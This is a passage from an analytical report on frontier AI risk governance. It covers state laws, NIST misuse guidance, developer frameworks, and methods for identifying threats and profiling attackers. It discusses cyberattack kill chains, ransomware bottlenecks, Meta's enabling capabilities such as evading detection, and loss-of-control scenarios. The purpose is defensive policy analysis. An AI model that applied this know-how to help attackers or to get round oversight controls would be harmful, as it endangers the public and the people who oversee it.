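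The omission matters less because the law's purpose also changed. The December 2025 text prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state needed a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to the developer. Under the replacement, the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes misleading statements, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. None of these violations requires proof that the developer caused a death. A victim seeking compensation would have to rely on other law, which the RAISE Act leaves in place, and therefore on the older reasoning about foreseeable acts.

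Two other deletions narrowed the law's coverage of indirect routes to harm. S. 6953-A treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, and the December text did so if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The replacement doesn't mention distillation, so a rival's distilled copy is covered only if it meets the general computing threshold. Both earlier texts also required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could combine the model with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. The replacement has no such requirement, so this testing is voluntary.

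Illinois's SB 315 doesn't add to the risks developers must cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring outside audits, which begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

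### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The main official American text on misuse is voluntary. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its second draft, from January 2025, covers the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to harm public safety or national security, but not accidental harm.

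Before training a model, the developer should write threat profiles that each identify the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, taking into account how many malicious actors there may be and whether the model lets them act more often or more cheaply.

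The draft sets no minimum number of victims. Its examples include weapons and cyberattacks, but also child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people. A fake intimate image may devastate one person but fall far short of a catastrophe, and the total harm from such images comes from many separate offenders. The draft therefore covers diffuse harm as long as each offender intends it.

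It is more lenient than the state laws on how to measure a model's risk. A developer should judge that risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same dangerous help, the developer can count its own contribution as small. California's exclusion for public information wouldn't allow that argument.

NIST did not finalize the draft in 2025. The draft was based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked later in January 2025, and in June the AI Safety Institute at NIST became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers can still use the draft as a guide, but they are not legally required to follow it.

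Two non-profit groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, had asked for a wider scope in their comments on the first draft, objecting that it left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (when a model confidently produces false information). They argued that people can deliberately misuse a model for these ends, for example by stripping its safeguards to produce material that promotes violence against minorities. They also argued that the harms the draft did cover are linked to discrimination, because intimate-image abuse disproportionately affects women and LGBTQ+ people, and a filter designed to stop it may wrongly remove innocent images of LGBTQ+ people.

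The first argument is strong for discrimination, because a person who uses a model to promote violence against a minority clearly intends harm. It is weaker for hallucination, which usually involves no attacker. The second argument is more about how a developer should assess and reduce a risk than about which risks belong in the document. The second draft still focused on deliberate misuse and referred developers to other guidance for the remaining risks.

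The four email cases described earlier show how much these laws and standards differ. The conclusions below are interpretations of the definitions, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

| Case | EU Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal writes phishing emails with the model | Only if the effects are large in scale | No, unless one incident is big enough and the model acts without supervision | Arguably, if it threatens public safety |
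| Criminal uses a marketing product | The same; the definition expects harm to pass through other firms | The same, if the model contributes materially | The same; the firm also has a role in managing the risk |
| Criminal uses a rival's distilled model | Unclear for the original developer | Unlikely, unless the rival's model is itself a frontier model | Covered mainly as a matter of protecting the model from unauthorised copying |
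| People stop trusting genuine email | Possibly, through the open search | No | No, because nobody intends it |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in response

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and a public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Its four risk categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the Code specifies. California's definition doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the EU Code.

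OpenAI took the figures in its definition of systemic risk from California's statute. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The statute also counts serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed none would meet its casualty figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI hasn't necessarily excluded injuries, because it presents the figures as examples within a broader definition. Its cyberattack category is broader than California's because it includes help to malicious people as well as attacks that a model carries out unsupervised.

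OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three categories. It sets three tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand, which is close to the position it took when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

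The law has so far changed which risks OpenAI lists more than what it measures. The Code requires OpenAI to consider manipulation, but the company still has not published a level of persuasive ability at which it would delay a model.

OpenAI also describes manipulation mostly as coordinated campaigns, such as election interference. This description doesn't obviously include the gradual effect of millions of honest users.

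Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's requirement, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The voluntary policy, by contrast, has no separate row for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not list manipulation in the announcement, which is consistent with California's law. But it has also signed the EU Code, which requires it to assess manipulation whether or not the compliance framework covers it.

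## How developers look for threats

Developers need a way to find threats before they can apply criteria to sort them. Most companies begin by asking experts how a disaster might happen. They can also work through lists of known risks, let testers experiment freely with a model, or use engineering methods for studying accidents. Each method tends to find a different kind of threat, mainly because each starts from a different question.

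### Workshops that start from a catastrophe

Developers usually pick a terrible outcome and ask how someone could bring it about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among its member companies, describes this process for cyberattacks. A company surveys experts or holds a workshop with AI researchers and security specialists. They look at past disasters such as the Morris Worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. Then they write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques the attacker would use, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

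The Forum also wants companies to write down their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources an attack would need, which lets other people challenge them. For example, a scenario might assume that the attackers already have access to a power company's network, which leaves much less for the model to help with. Some companies could also run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident stage by stage.

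A workshop produces a few detailed scenarios, which a developer can turn into tests. Its main weakness is that the scenarios depend on who attends. A group of virologists and network specialists will mostly think of pandemics and network intrusions. Meta, which runs such workshops, acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario and that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop.

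Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from Oxford, that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. The experts may therefore have to imagine how people could misuse products that nobody has designed yet.

### Finding the hardest stage of an attack

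A scenario such as "criminals shut down a hospital for ransom" is too broad to test. Security analysts therefore divide an attack into the steps the attacker must complete, a sequence they call a kill chain. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final objective. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, is more detailed. It lists tactics, which are attackers' immediate goals, and the techniques they use to achieve each one.

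The analyst goes through the stages of a scenario and asks which ones stop most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum calls those stages bottlenecks and says finding them lets a developer focus its safety work where a model's help would matter most. It also recommends checking the analysis against evidence from real attacks, such as the annual M-Trends report from the security firm Mandiant.

A hypothetical gang uses ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang has enough skilled people for 400 hours of work a month, and each attack takes 100 hours. These figures are invented, and a real campaign would be messier. The table compares two kinds of help from AI, each of which cuts the time for one stage of an attack by 80%.

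| Stage | Hours today | If AI helps with getting in | If AI helps with taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the company's network | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Taking control of the network | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Finding and copying valuable data | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Locking the company's systems | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negotiating and collecting payment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours per attack | 100 | 96 | 52 |
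| Attacks per month | 4 | about 4.2 | about 7.7 |

Breaking in was already easy, so AI help with that stage saves the gang only four hours and allows one extra attack every six months. Cutting the time needed to take control by the same proportion nearly doubles the number of attacks. Negotiation then becomes the longest stage, so the analyst should ask whether AI could speed that up too.

The difference is greater for a gang of beginners who can't take control of a network. They complete no attacks, however much a model improves their phishing emails, but a model that can take control of the network for them might allow their first successful attack.

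Bottleneck analysis works less well when many attackers each gain a little. If 300 gangs like the one in the table got the same help with getting in, there would be about 600 more attacks a year, even though no gang's bottleneck had moved. An analyst who studied one gang at a time would call the help minor. The Frontier Model Forum asks, but does not answer, how developers should treat help that adds up across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one actor carry out a very large attack.

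The method can also give a developer a reason not to test for something. Meta, like OpenAI, points to the difficulty of getting nuclear materials. It considers this the main bottleneck and hasn't yet decided whether to build tests for nuclear and radiological risks. This is reasonable as long as models can't make these materials easier to get, which developers should check again as models improve.

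### From outcome to test at Meta

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, shows how a developer can turn a workshop's results into a scored test. Meta's staff start with catastrophic outcomes, work out scenarios that could lead to them, and then identify the abilities a model would need, which Meta calls enabling capabilities. Outside experts take part where relevant, as do government officials for certain risks.

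One of Meta's outcomes is that AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, AI contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation whose security is typical of its kind. The attackers might want a ransom or the company's most valuable secrets, and AI makes the attack much cheaper or faster. Meta gives four examples of enabling capabilities:

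- running an entire intrusion into a well-defended company without setting off its alarms
- writing highly targeted phishing messages on a massive scale
- creating malware that reliably evades common detection tools
- mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could

Meta first tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Meta measures how likely the model is to solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. If that figure is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower and doesn't need to run more realistic tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and won't deploy it as planned until Meta has run harder tests.

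In the harder tests, the model may have to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, or automate a stage of an attack that Meta has identified as a current bottleneck. Meta's example of a high-risk result is a model completing at least one realistic attack on a corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alert.

It isn't clear whether automating one bottleneck would also be enough for a high rating. In the ransomware example, a model that only helped the gang take control of networks would nearly double the gang's attacks, even if the model couldn't complete an attack alone. Meta's underlying standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which suggests that this help should count, but its example of a high-risk result is more demanding.

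Outsiders can't easily check whether Meta has chosen the right bottlenecks either. The company doesn't publish the full steps in each scenario because it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. It has good reason to be careful, since a precise account of what holds attackers back might help them.

The wording of an outcome can greatly change how much a framework covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces a scenario from Meta's 2025 framework in which AI completely automates an attack on a company with state-of-the-art defences. The equivalent scenario in the 2026 version requires only that AI contribute substantially to an attack on a company with typical defences. The 2026 wording covers many more plausible crimes, including attacks in which a human criminal does much of the work.

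### Lists of known risks

A developer can check its workshop results against an existing list, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from earlier research and sorted by cause and subject. The developer goes through the entries, asks whether its model could contribute to each one, and records the risks it needs to investigate. It should also record why it dismissed the others, so that someone can revisit those decisions.

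Lists are useful because they don't depend on what a particular group of experts happens to think of. A team of weapons specialists might never raise discrimination or excessive reliance on AI, but both are common in lists of AI risks. Koessler and Schuett, whom Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommend such lists to reduce blind spots, but warn that they take a long time to develop and can seem complete when they aren't.

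A list entry also contains little detail about how the harm would happen. "Cyberattack", for example, doesn't specify an attacker, a target or a bottleneck, so the developer still has to write a scenario before it can design a test.

Databases of past incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, give more detail about real events, but many rely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the reported events may be those that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious. A developer can add misuse it has seen on its own service, but records of past events still leave out any kind of misuse that hasn't happened yet.

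### Red-teaming without a fixed target

Most red-teaming starts with a specific suspicion, for example that users could get past a model's safeguards. In exploratory red-teaming, testers have no particular harm in mind. They are given time to use the model and look for abilities or behaviour that nobody expected.

Developers might find a new type of risk, or a new route to a familiar one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a model that can take in much more text at once than earlier models. This might make it better at tasks it has seen no examples of, and so change the risk in an area the developer thought it understood. Participants in a workshop held before anyone had used the model could easily miss this.

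The results depend heavily on the testers. Someone with no training in chemistry may not recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry, so the team needs a wide range of expertise as well as generous access to the model. It is also hard to know when to stop, because finding nothing after two weeks may mean that the model is safe or that the testers looked in the wrong places. A few dozen testers can't reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model every day, so this method is better for finding surprising abilities than for detecting slow changes in society.

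### Hazard methods from other industries

Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants have to find dangers that nobody intends. One of their tools is the fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It resembles Schneier's attack tree, but it can include accidental causes, such as a broken valve or a tired operator, as well as sabotage. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work in the other direction, asking how each part of the system could fail and what would happen next.

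In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to features of a system to find ways it might depart from its design, then looks for the causes and consequences of each departure. For a model that writes emails, the team could apply "more" to the number of messages people send with it, and ask what happens if they send fifty times as many polished, personal emails as before. Even without considering criminals, someone might well answer that recipients would start ignoring such emails, including genuine ones from their bank.

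These methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a chemical plant. A plant has a fixed design and a narrow purpose, so engineers can recognise when it deviates from them. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so a team could spend years applying guidewords to its uses. Ziosi and colleagues say that the complexity of frontier AI strains methods developed for bounded, predictable systems.

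Some methods may need only modest changes. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett consider fishbone analysis useful for AI when uncertainty is high. In this method, a team draws an unwanted event as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones. But Koessler and Schuett think it works poorly when causes feed back on one another, as when competing developers respond to each other's decisions. Other researchers have proposed listing an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (what its setting allows it to do) and tracing how each could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues still list complex interactions and unknown risks among the problems that existing techniques handle badly.

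### How thoroughly companies promise to search

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI have graded how far companies commit themselves to this kind of work. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first appeared in December 2025, and the scores below come from a 2026 revision. They judged twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score and has three parts:

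- Known risks (40%): whether the framework covers the main risks in the research literature and justifies any it leaves out.
- Unknown risks (20%): whether the company commits to an open-ended search for new risks before release, by its own staff and by outsiders.
- Risk modelling (40%): whether the company traces how each risk could lead to harm, publishes the results, explains its method and has outsiders check the work.

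The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. The median for risk identification was 16%, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives these results for five of the best-known developers:

| Company | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
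| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% |

OpenAI came first because it covers more of the known risks and explains its choices better than most. Meta did best on risk modelling because it publishes scenarios for each of its catastrophic outcomes, and xAI came second, partly because it sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

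The largest gap was in the search for unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave nine of the twelve companies a score of zero, and gave Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA 10% or less. OpenAI had done better in 2023, when its framework promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk. No company scored above 10% for feeding the results of red-teaming back into its risk models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out.

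These scores measure what companies promise in one type of document, which may differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the framework SaferAI graded didn't commit to it. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a company never looks for new risks, but it means outsiders can't hold the company to a promise to look.

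The study graded Meta's 2025 framework, not version 2. The new version says Meta will hold exercises to consider whether models with new capabilities pose novel risks, which might earn the framework a better score. But Meta still red-teams a model for cyber, chemical and biological risks only after it has done well enough on tests in those areas, so this red-teaming serves to examine known risks more closely.

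Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how people will get access to it, what it will connect to and how they will use it. Two of the SaferAI researchers also contributed to their review, so the criticisms aren't fully independent, but anyone can check this one against the frameworks. Meta's tests for cyberattacks fit it fairly well. Meta takes the planned type of release into account, but the tests measure the model's skill at hacking.

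Some of these gaps should be easier to close than others. Ziosi and colleagues classify the neglect of access and use as a failure to apply what risk managers already know, so companies could begin to correct it now. They treat two other problems as challenges to traditional risk management itself: identifying unprecedented events, and anticipating harms that emerge only after other firms build products on a model.

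### Why a search that starts with an attacker misses other harms

In a workshop about attacks, the experts find each step by asking what the attacker would do to reach a goal. They can't answer that question for a harm nobody intends. For example, nobody plans the loss of trust in email, so an attack tree for it would have no goal at the top.

The later steps don't help much either. Writing and sending an email is easy for everyone involved, so an analyst won't find a bottleneck. Testing the model's abilities would also reveal little, because a model that writes no better than last year's could do far more damage if ten times as many people used it.

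Experts could start from the loss of trust and leave open who or what might cause it. They could do this with a fault tree, or in a workshop if the company chose. But a company's criteria may already exclude loss of trust. Meta's, for example, exclude gradual harms that society could partly repair.

Meta also studies loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It starts with the controls that people rely on and asks how each could fail, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. For example, an organisation could come to depend on AI so heavily that its staff get out of practice and can't step in when the system malfunctions. No one in this scenario means any harm, and the problem may develop gradually. Meta lists it as an emerging risk that needs more research, and expects assessing it to require new kinds of tests and monitoring, including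 analysis of how Meta uses AI internally.

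## Describing the attacker: skill, money, time and organisation

The choice of attacker in a scenario strongly affects the results of later tests. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme already has scientists, laboratories and money, so we can't infer from that statement what a student working alone could do with the same model. James Zhang cites the case in his 2026 master's capstone at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind.

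The number of attempts can change the result. Meta's cut-off for harder hacking tests is a 75% chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The model falls well below Meta's cut-off, but an attacker who could pay for a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed with it. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks the necessary knowledge may fail every time. However, Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on cyber tasks were higher with larger computing budgets.

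OpenAI says its tests should approximate the most that an attacker in its threat model could get from the AI. It therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker could. This way of testing assumes an attacker who is good at using AI, but it doesn't specify how much the attacker knows about biology or hacking, or how long they would keep trying.

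### How twelve developers describe attackers

Zhang collected every phrase that describes an attacker in twelve developers' frontier safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. He covered only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The table gives his findings for ten of the developers.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level understanding |
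| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; a well-resourced, highly skilled group | Only a comparison with the time and cost of a human expert team |
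| Microsoft | People with a science education; experts with PhDs | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts and terrorists | "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | None |

A few of these descriptions are specific enough to guide a test. For instance, Amazon or Microsoft could recruit people with the right level of education. It's much harder to know whom to recruit as a "low to medium resourced" actor, because the phrase gives no amount of money and could also refer to staff or equipment.

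Zhang gives "terrorists" as an example of a bare label. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the word, but it also defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI kept that definition in its Frontier Governance Framework, published a month after Zhang's cut-off. The newer document also describes the attackers in its middle cyber tier as "small organizations", without saying how small. Meta says its current scenarios consider both state and non-state actors and distinguish high skill from low. Anthropic has revised its definitions over time, but in July 2026 it still separated people with basic training from well-resourced teams.

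The survey covers only companies that have published a frontier safety policy. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not publicly described their attackers. These developers arguably have more need to, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after release.

### Six attributes

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into tiers. One is technical sophistication, which means skill with AI models. Another is domain knowledge, which means what the attacker knows, without help from AI, about a field that can be used to cause harm, such as virology or hacking.

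| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts existing services | Runs own model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Modifies model weights | Makes new breakthroughs |
| Domain knowledge | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Can plan an approach | Works and fixes problems independently | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
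| Infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | – |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Up to a week | Up to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Five attributes have five tiers each and infrastructure has four, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Many describe attackers who are unlikely to exist, such as an institution of 100 people with less than $1,000 and less than a day to act.

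Zhang took most of the tiers from research on terrorism, cybersecurity and expertise. For money, he looked at what attackers had spent. The 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost at most about $75. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. The infrastructure tiers depend first on access, then on control, then on scale. A researcher who uses a university laboratory can do things that the public can't but, unlike a group that owns its laboratory, can be locked out.

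Describing each attribute separately is useful because attackers are often strong in one and weak in another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for several months with a university laboratory and very little money. Another is a group of five criminals who have moderate funds and rented infrastructure, know little about their target, and want to be paid quickly. The two need different help from a model, though both might be called "moderately capable". Because the researcher already knows the science, Zhang suggests testing how well the model helps people with that expertise to plan. For the criminals, he would test whether it speeds up their research on targets and lets them carry out attacks they don't fully understand.

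The other attributes affect the design of a test too. If the attacker can modify weights, testers should try retraining the model as well as writing clever prompts. If the attacker is a group, several people should work together over several sessions. Testers can also complete the steps that the attacker could manage alone, so that the model's failure on one of those steps doesn't hide the help it could give with a later one.

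Zhang's own scores show that the tiers are open to interpretation. He puts the microbiologist in the second tier for technical sophistication, which means running one's own model, but describes the microbiologist as having minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots. He puts the criminals in the third tier for infrastructure, which means facilities they own and control, although they rent theirs. In both cases the tier below seems to fit better. Zhang assessed the taxonomy's quality himself. A useful next step would be to have several people score the same attackers independently and see how often they agree.

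### Placing Magic's attacker on the tiers

Magic, which develops AI for programming, gives one of the fullest descriptions in the survey. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor at the level of "a talented Computer Science undergrad" who spends three months, uses $1 million worth of computing, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The placements below are an interpretation of that wording.

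| Attribute | What Magic specifies | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Nothing about skill with AI | Unstated |
| Domain knowledge | Undergraduate computer science | 2 or 3 |
| Organisation | An "actor", in the singular | Unstated, probably 1 |
| Infrastructure | Nothing beyond the computing | Unstated |
| Money | $1 million for computing alone | 3 or 4 |
| Time | Three months | 4 |

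A computer science degree may include little or no hacking, so the attacker's domain knowledge could be in either of two tiers. The budget is on the boundary between the third and fourth tiers, so any spending on wages or equipment would push it into the fourth.

The description still fits 5 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 400 of the 12,500 profiles. If "actor" means one person or a very small cluster, it fits 80.

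Some of the differences among those 80 would require a very different test. An attacker who can only write prompts might spend the whole $1 million on attempts through a company's hosted service, where the company might notice. To represent that person, testers need a large budget for repeated attempts. An attacker who can modify weights might retrain an open-weight model on private machines and never contact its developer, so the testers would need a retrained model. Infrastructure also matters, because someone with administrator access to a power company's computers has already completed a stage of the attack at which another undergraduate might fail.

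Even so, Magic's description is much more useful than a phrase like "well-resourced". A developer could recruit talented students, give them three months and a fixed budget, and see how far they got against a simulated network. Critics who thought the budget was too small could object to a specific number.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used a simpler scheme in a 2024 report on preventing the theft of model weights. It divided attackers into five levels of operational capacity, which Zhang summarises:

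1. amateurs
2. professionals making an opportunistic attempt
3. organised cybercriminals, and insiders
4. institutions with leading cyber abilities, on a routine operation
5. the very best of those institutions, on an operation they treat as a top priority

RAND considered much the same factors as Zhang, including the number of people involved and their knowledge, infrastructure, money and time, but combined them into one scale. At the second level, for example, the attacker is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

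A single scale of attacker strength works well for theft because a company needs to decide how strong an attacker to defend against, and defences that stop a leading intelligence agency will probably stop most criminals too. It works less well for misuse. Magic's attacker has a hundred times the maximum budget at RAND's second level, and more time, but may know less about security. Moving that attacker to the third level would account for the extra money but would also suggest the skills and organisation of a crime syndicate.

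In a passage Zhang quotes from its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at RAND's third level. This is reasonable if the person who wants the weapon also has to steal the model, but it doesn't cover a more capable thief who takes the weights and sells or publishes them.

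### Why attackers are hard to describe in advance

There are few past cases to learn from, and even fewer involve advanced AI. Zhang relies partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. To estimate planning time, he uses a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, but only 272 had usable information. About half of those took 95 days or less to plan. His main source on cyberattacks is the security firm Mandiant, which found that in 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days inside a network before being detected.

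Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism figures measure preparation while the cyber figures measure the attack, so he treats both as rough proxies. The cyber figures also depend on how quickly defenders catch the intruder, since someone who planned to stay for a year but was caught on the second day counts as a short case. He calls the top tier for money a preliminary attempt because there is little evidence on expensive operations.

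Historical records are also limited because they come from a period when ambitious attacks required rare skills, and many people who lacked those skills may never have tried. If AI supplies the skills, some of those people could become the main concern, and they are largely missing from the records.

Zhang deliberately leaves out motive because he wants to describe what attackers can do without tying a profile to an identity or affiliation. In his two examples, the microbiologist's radical beliefs and the criminals' desire for money appear only in the accompanying text, and swapping them wouldn't change the scores. But motive affects what people attempt. A ransomware gang has little reason to release a pathogen, and criminals who hope to strike again next month will avoid risks that someone prepared to die would accept. A profile also doesn't show how many people fit it or how many of them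 want to cause harm, and a developer needs estimates of both to judge how likely an attack is.

Models can also supply some of the abilities that the tiers measure. Zhang avoids part of this problem by assessing domain knowledge before the attacker gets any help from AI. Technical sophistication is harder to assess this way, because a beginner can ask one model for help with running or retraining another. In cybersecurity, the attacker's own knowledge may be starting to matter less. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". An attacker with unrestricted use of such a model might need little knowledge of hacking. Organisation could change too, if one person can direct many AI agents to do work that once took a group. Developers can deal with this by assigning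 the attacker's tiers before the model gives any help and then measuring the improvement, which is roughly what uplift trials do.

Attackers can hire people with the skills they lack. Zhang uses "infrastructure" to mean what attackers control now and "money" to mean what they could acquire, including staff and outside services. The ransomware group Conti, for example, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. For such a group, a better test is whether a model lets it run more attacks with the same staff. Testing whether the model could teach the group's leaders to hack would make little sense, because they can already pay hackers.

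Recruiting is much riskier for someone planning a biological attack than for a rich criminal gang, because any scientist they approach might go to the police. A model could therefore make more difference to that person than to the gang, even if both lacked the same amount of knowledge. A good profile of an attacker would include the people they could realistically recruit, as well as those already in the group.

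Publishing attacker profiles carries some risk. Zhang wants developers to include them in their safety policies and to explain, when they release a model, how their tests matched the attackers they had described. An outside body would check both documents and keep a public registry of the tiers developers had tested and the remaining gaps. Attackers could read about those gaps, and Zhang accepts that the registry would have to omit some sensitive information. The tiers alone reveal very little, because a description such as "five people, one month, $50,000" doesn't explain how to attack a hospital. The danger is greater if a developer also publishes results that show which stages of an attack those five people could now complete.

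The registry would help significantly by requiring developers to name an attacker before they saw any results. Otherwise, a company whose model helped graduates but not beginners could report only the result for beginners. Medical researchers register their trial plans for a similar reason.

### Would a shared taxonomy hide disagreement?

Zhang acknowledges that companies might find a shared taxonomy "overly constraining" because their threat models differ. A shared taxonomy could also hide honest disagreement, because two companies might choose the same tiers but understand them differently or think that something else about the attacker matters more.

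Zhang replies that companies don't have to agree on a threat model to describe their attackers in the same terms. One could test for a lone novice and another for a well-funded team, and their attacker profiles would make the difference obvious. At present, he argues, two companies can seem to be measuring the same risk when they have different attackers in mind and are therefore measuring the model's effect from different baselines.

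He draws a comparison with agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found in 2022 that the correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in which attributes the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38% of the divergence. That is a good argument for a common list of attributes, but the other 62% had other causes, so the agencies would still have disagreed considerably if they had all used the same list.

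Zhang's reply works best when companies disagree about an attacker's tier, because anyone can compare the two profiles. It is weaker when they disagree about which attributes matter. Zhang's table has no row for motive, for example, which a developer might consider decisive. Zhang lets users add rows, but if each company adds different ones, their profiles will again be hard to compare.

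## Employees, governments and the developer itself as possible misusers

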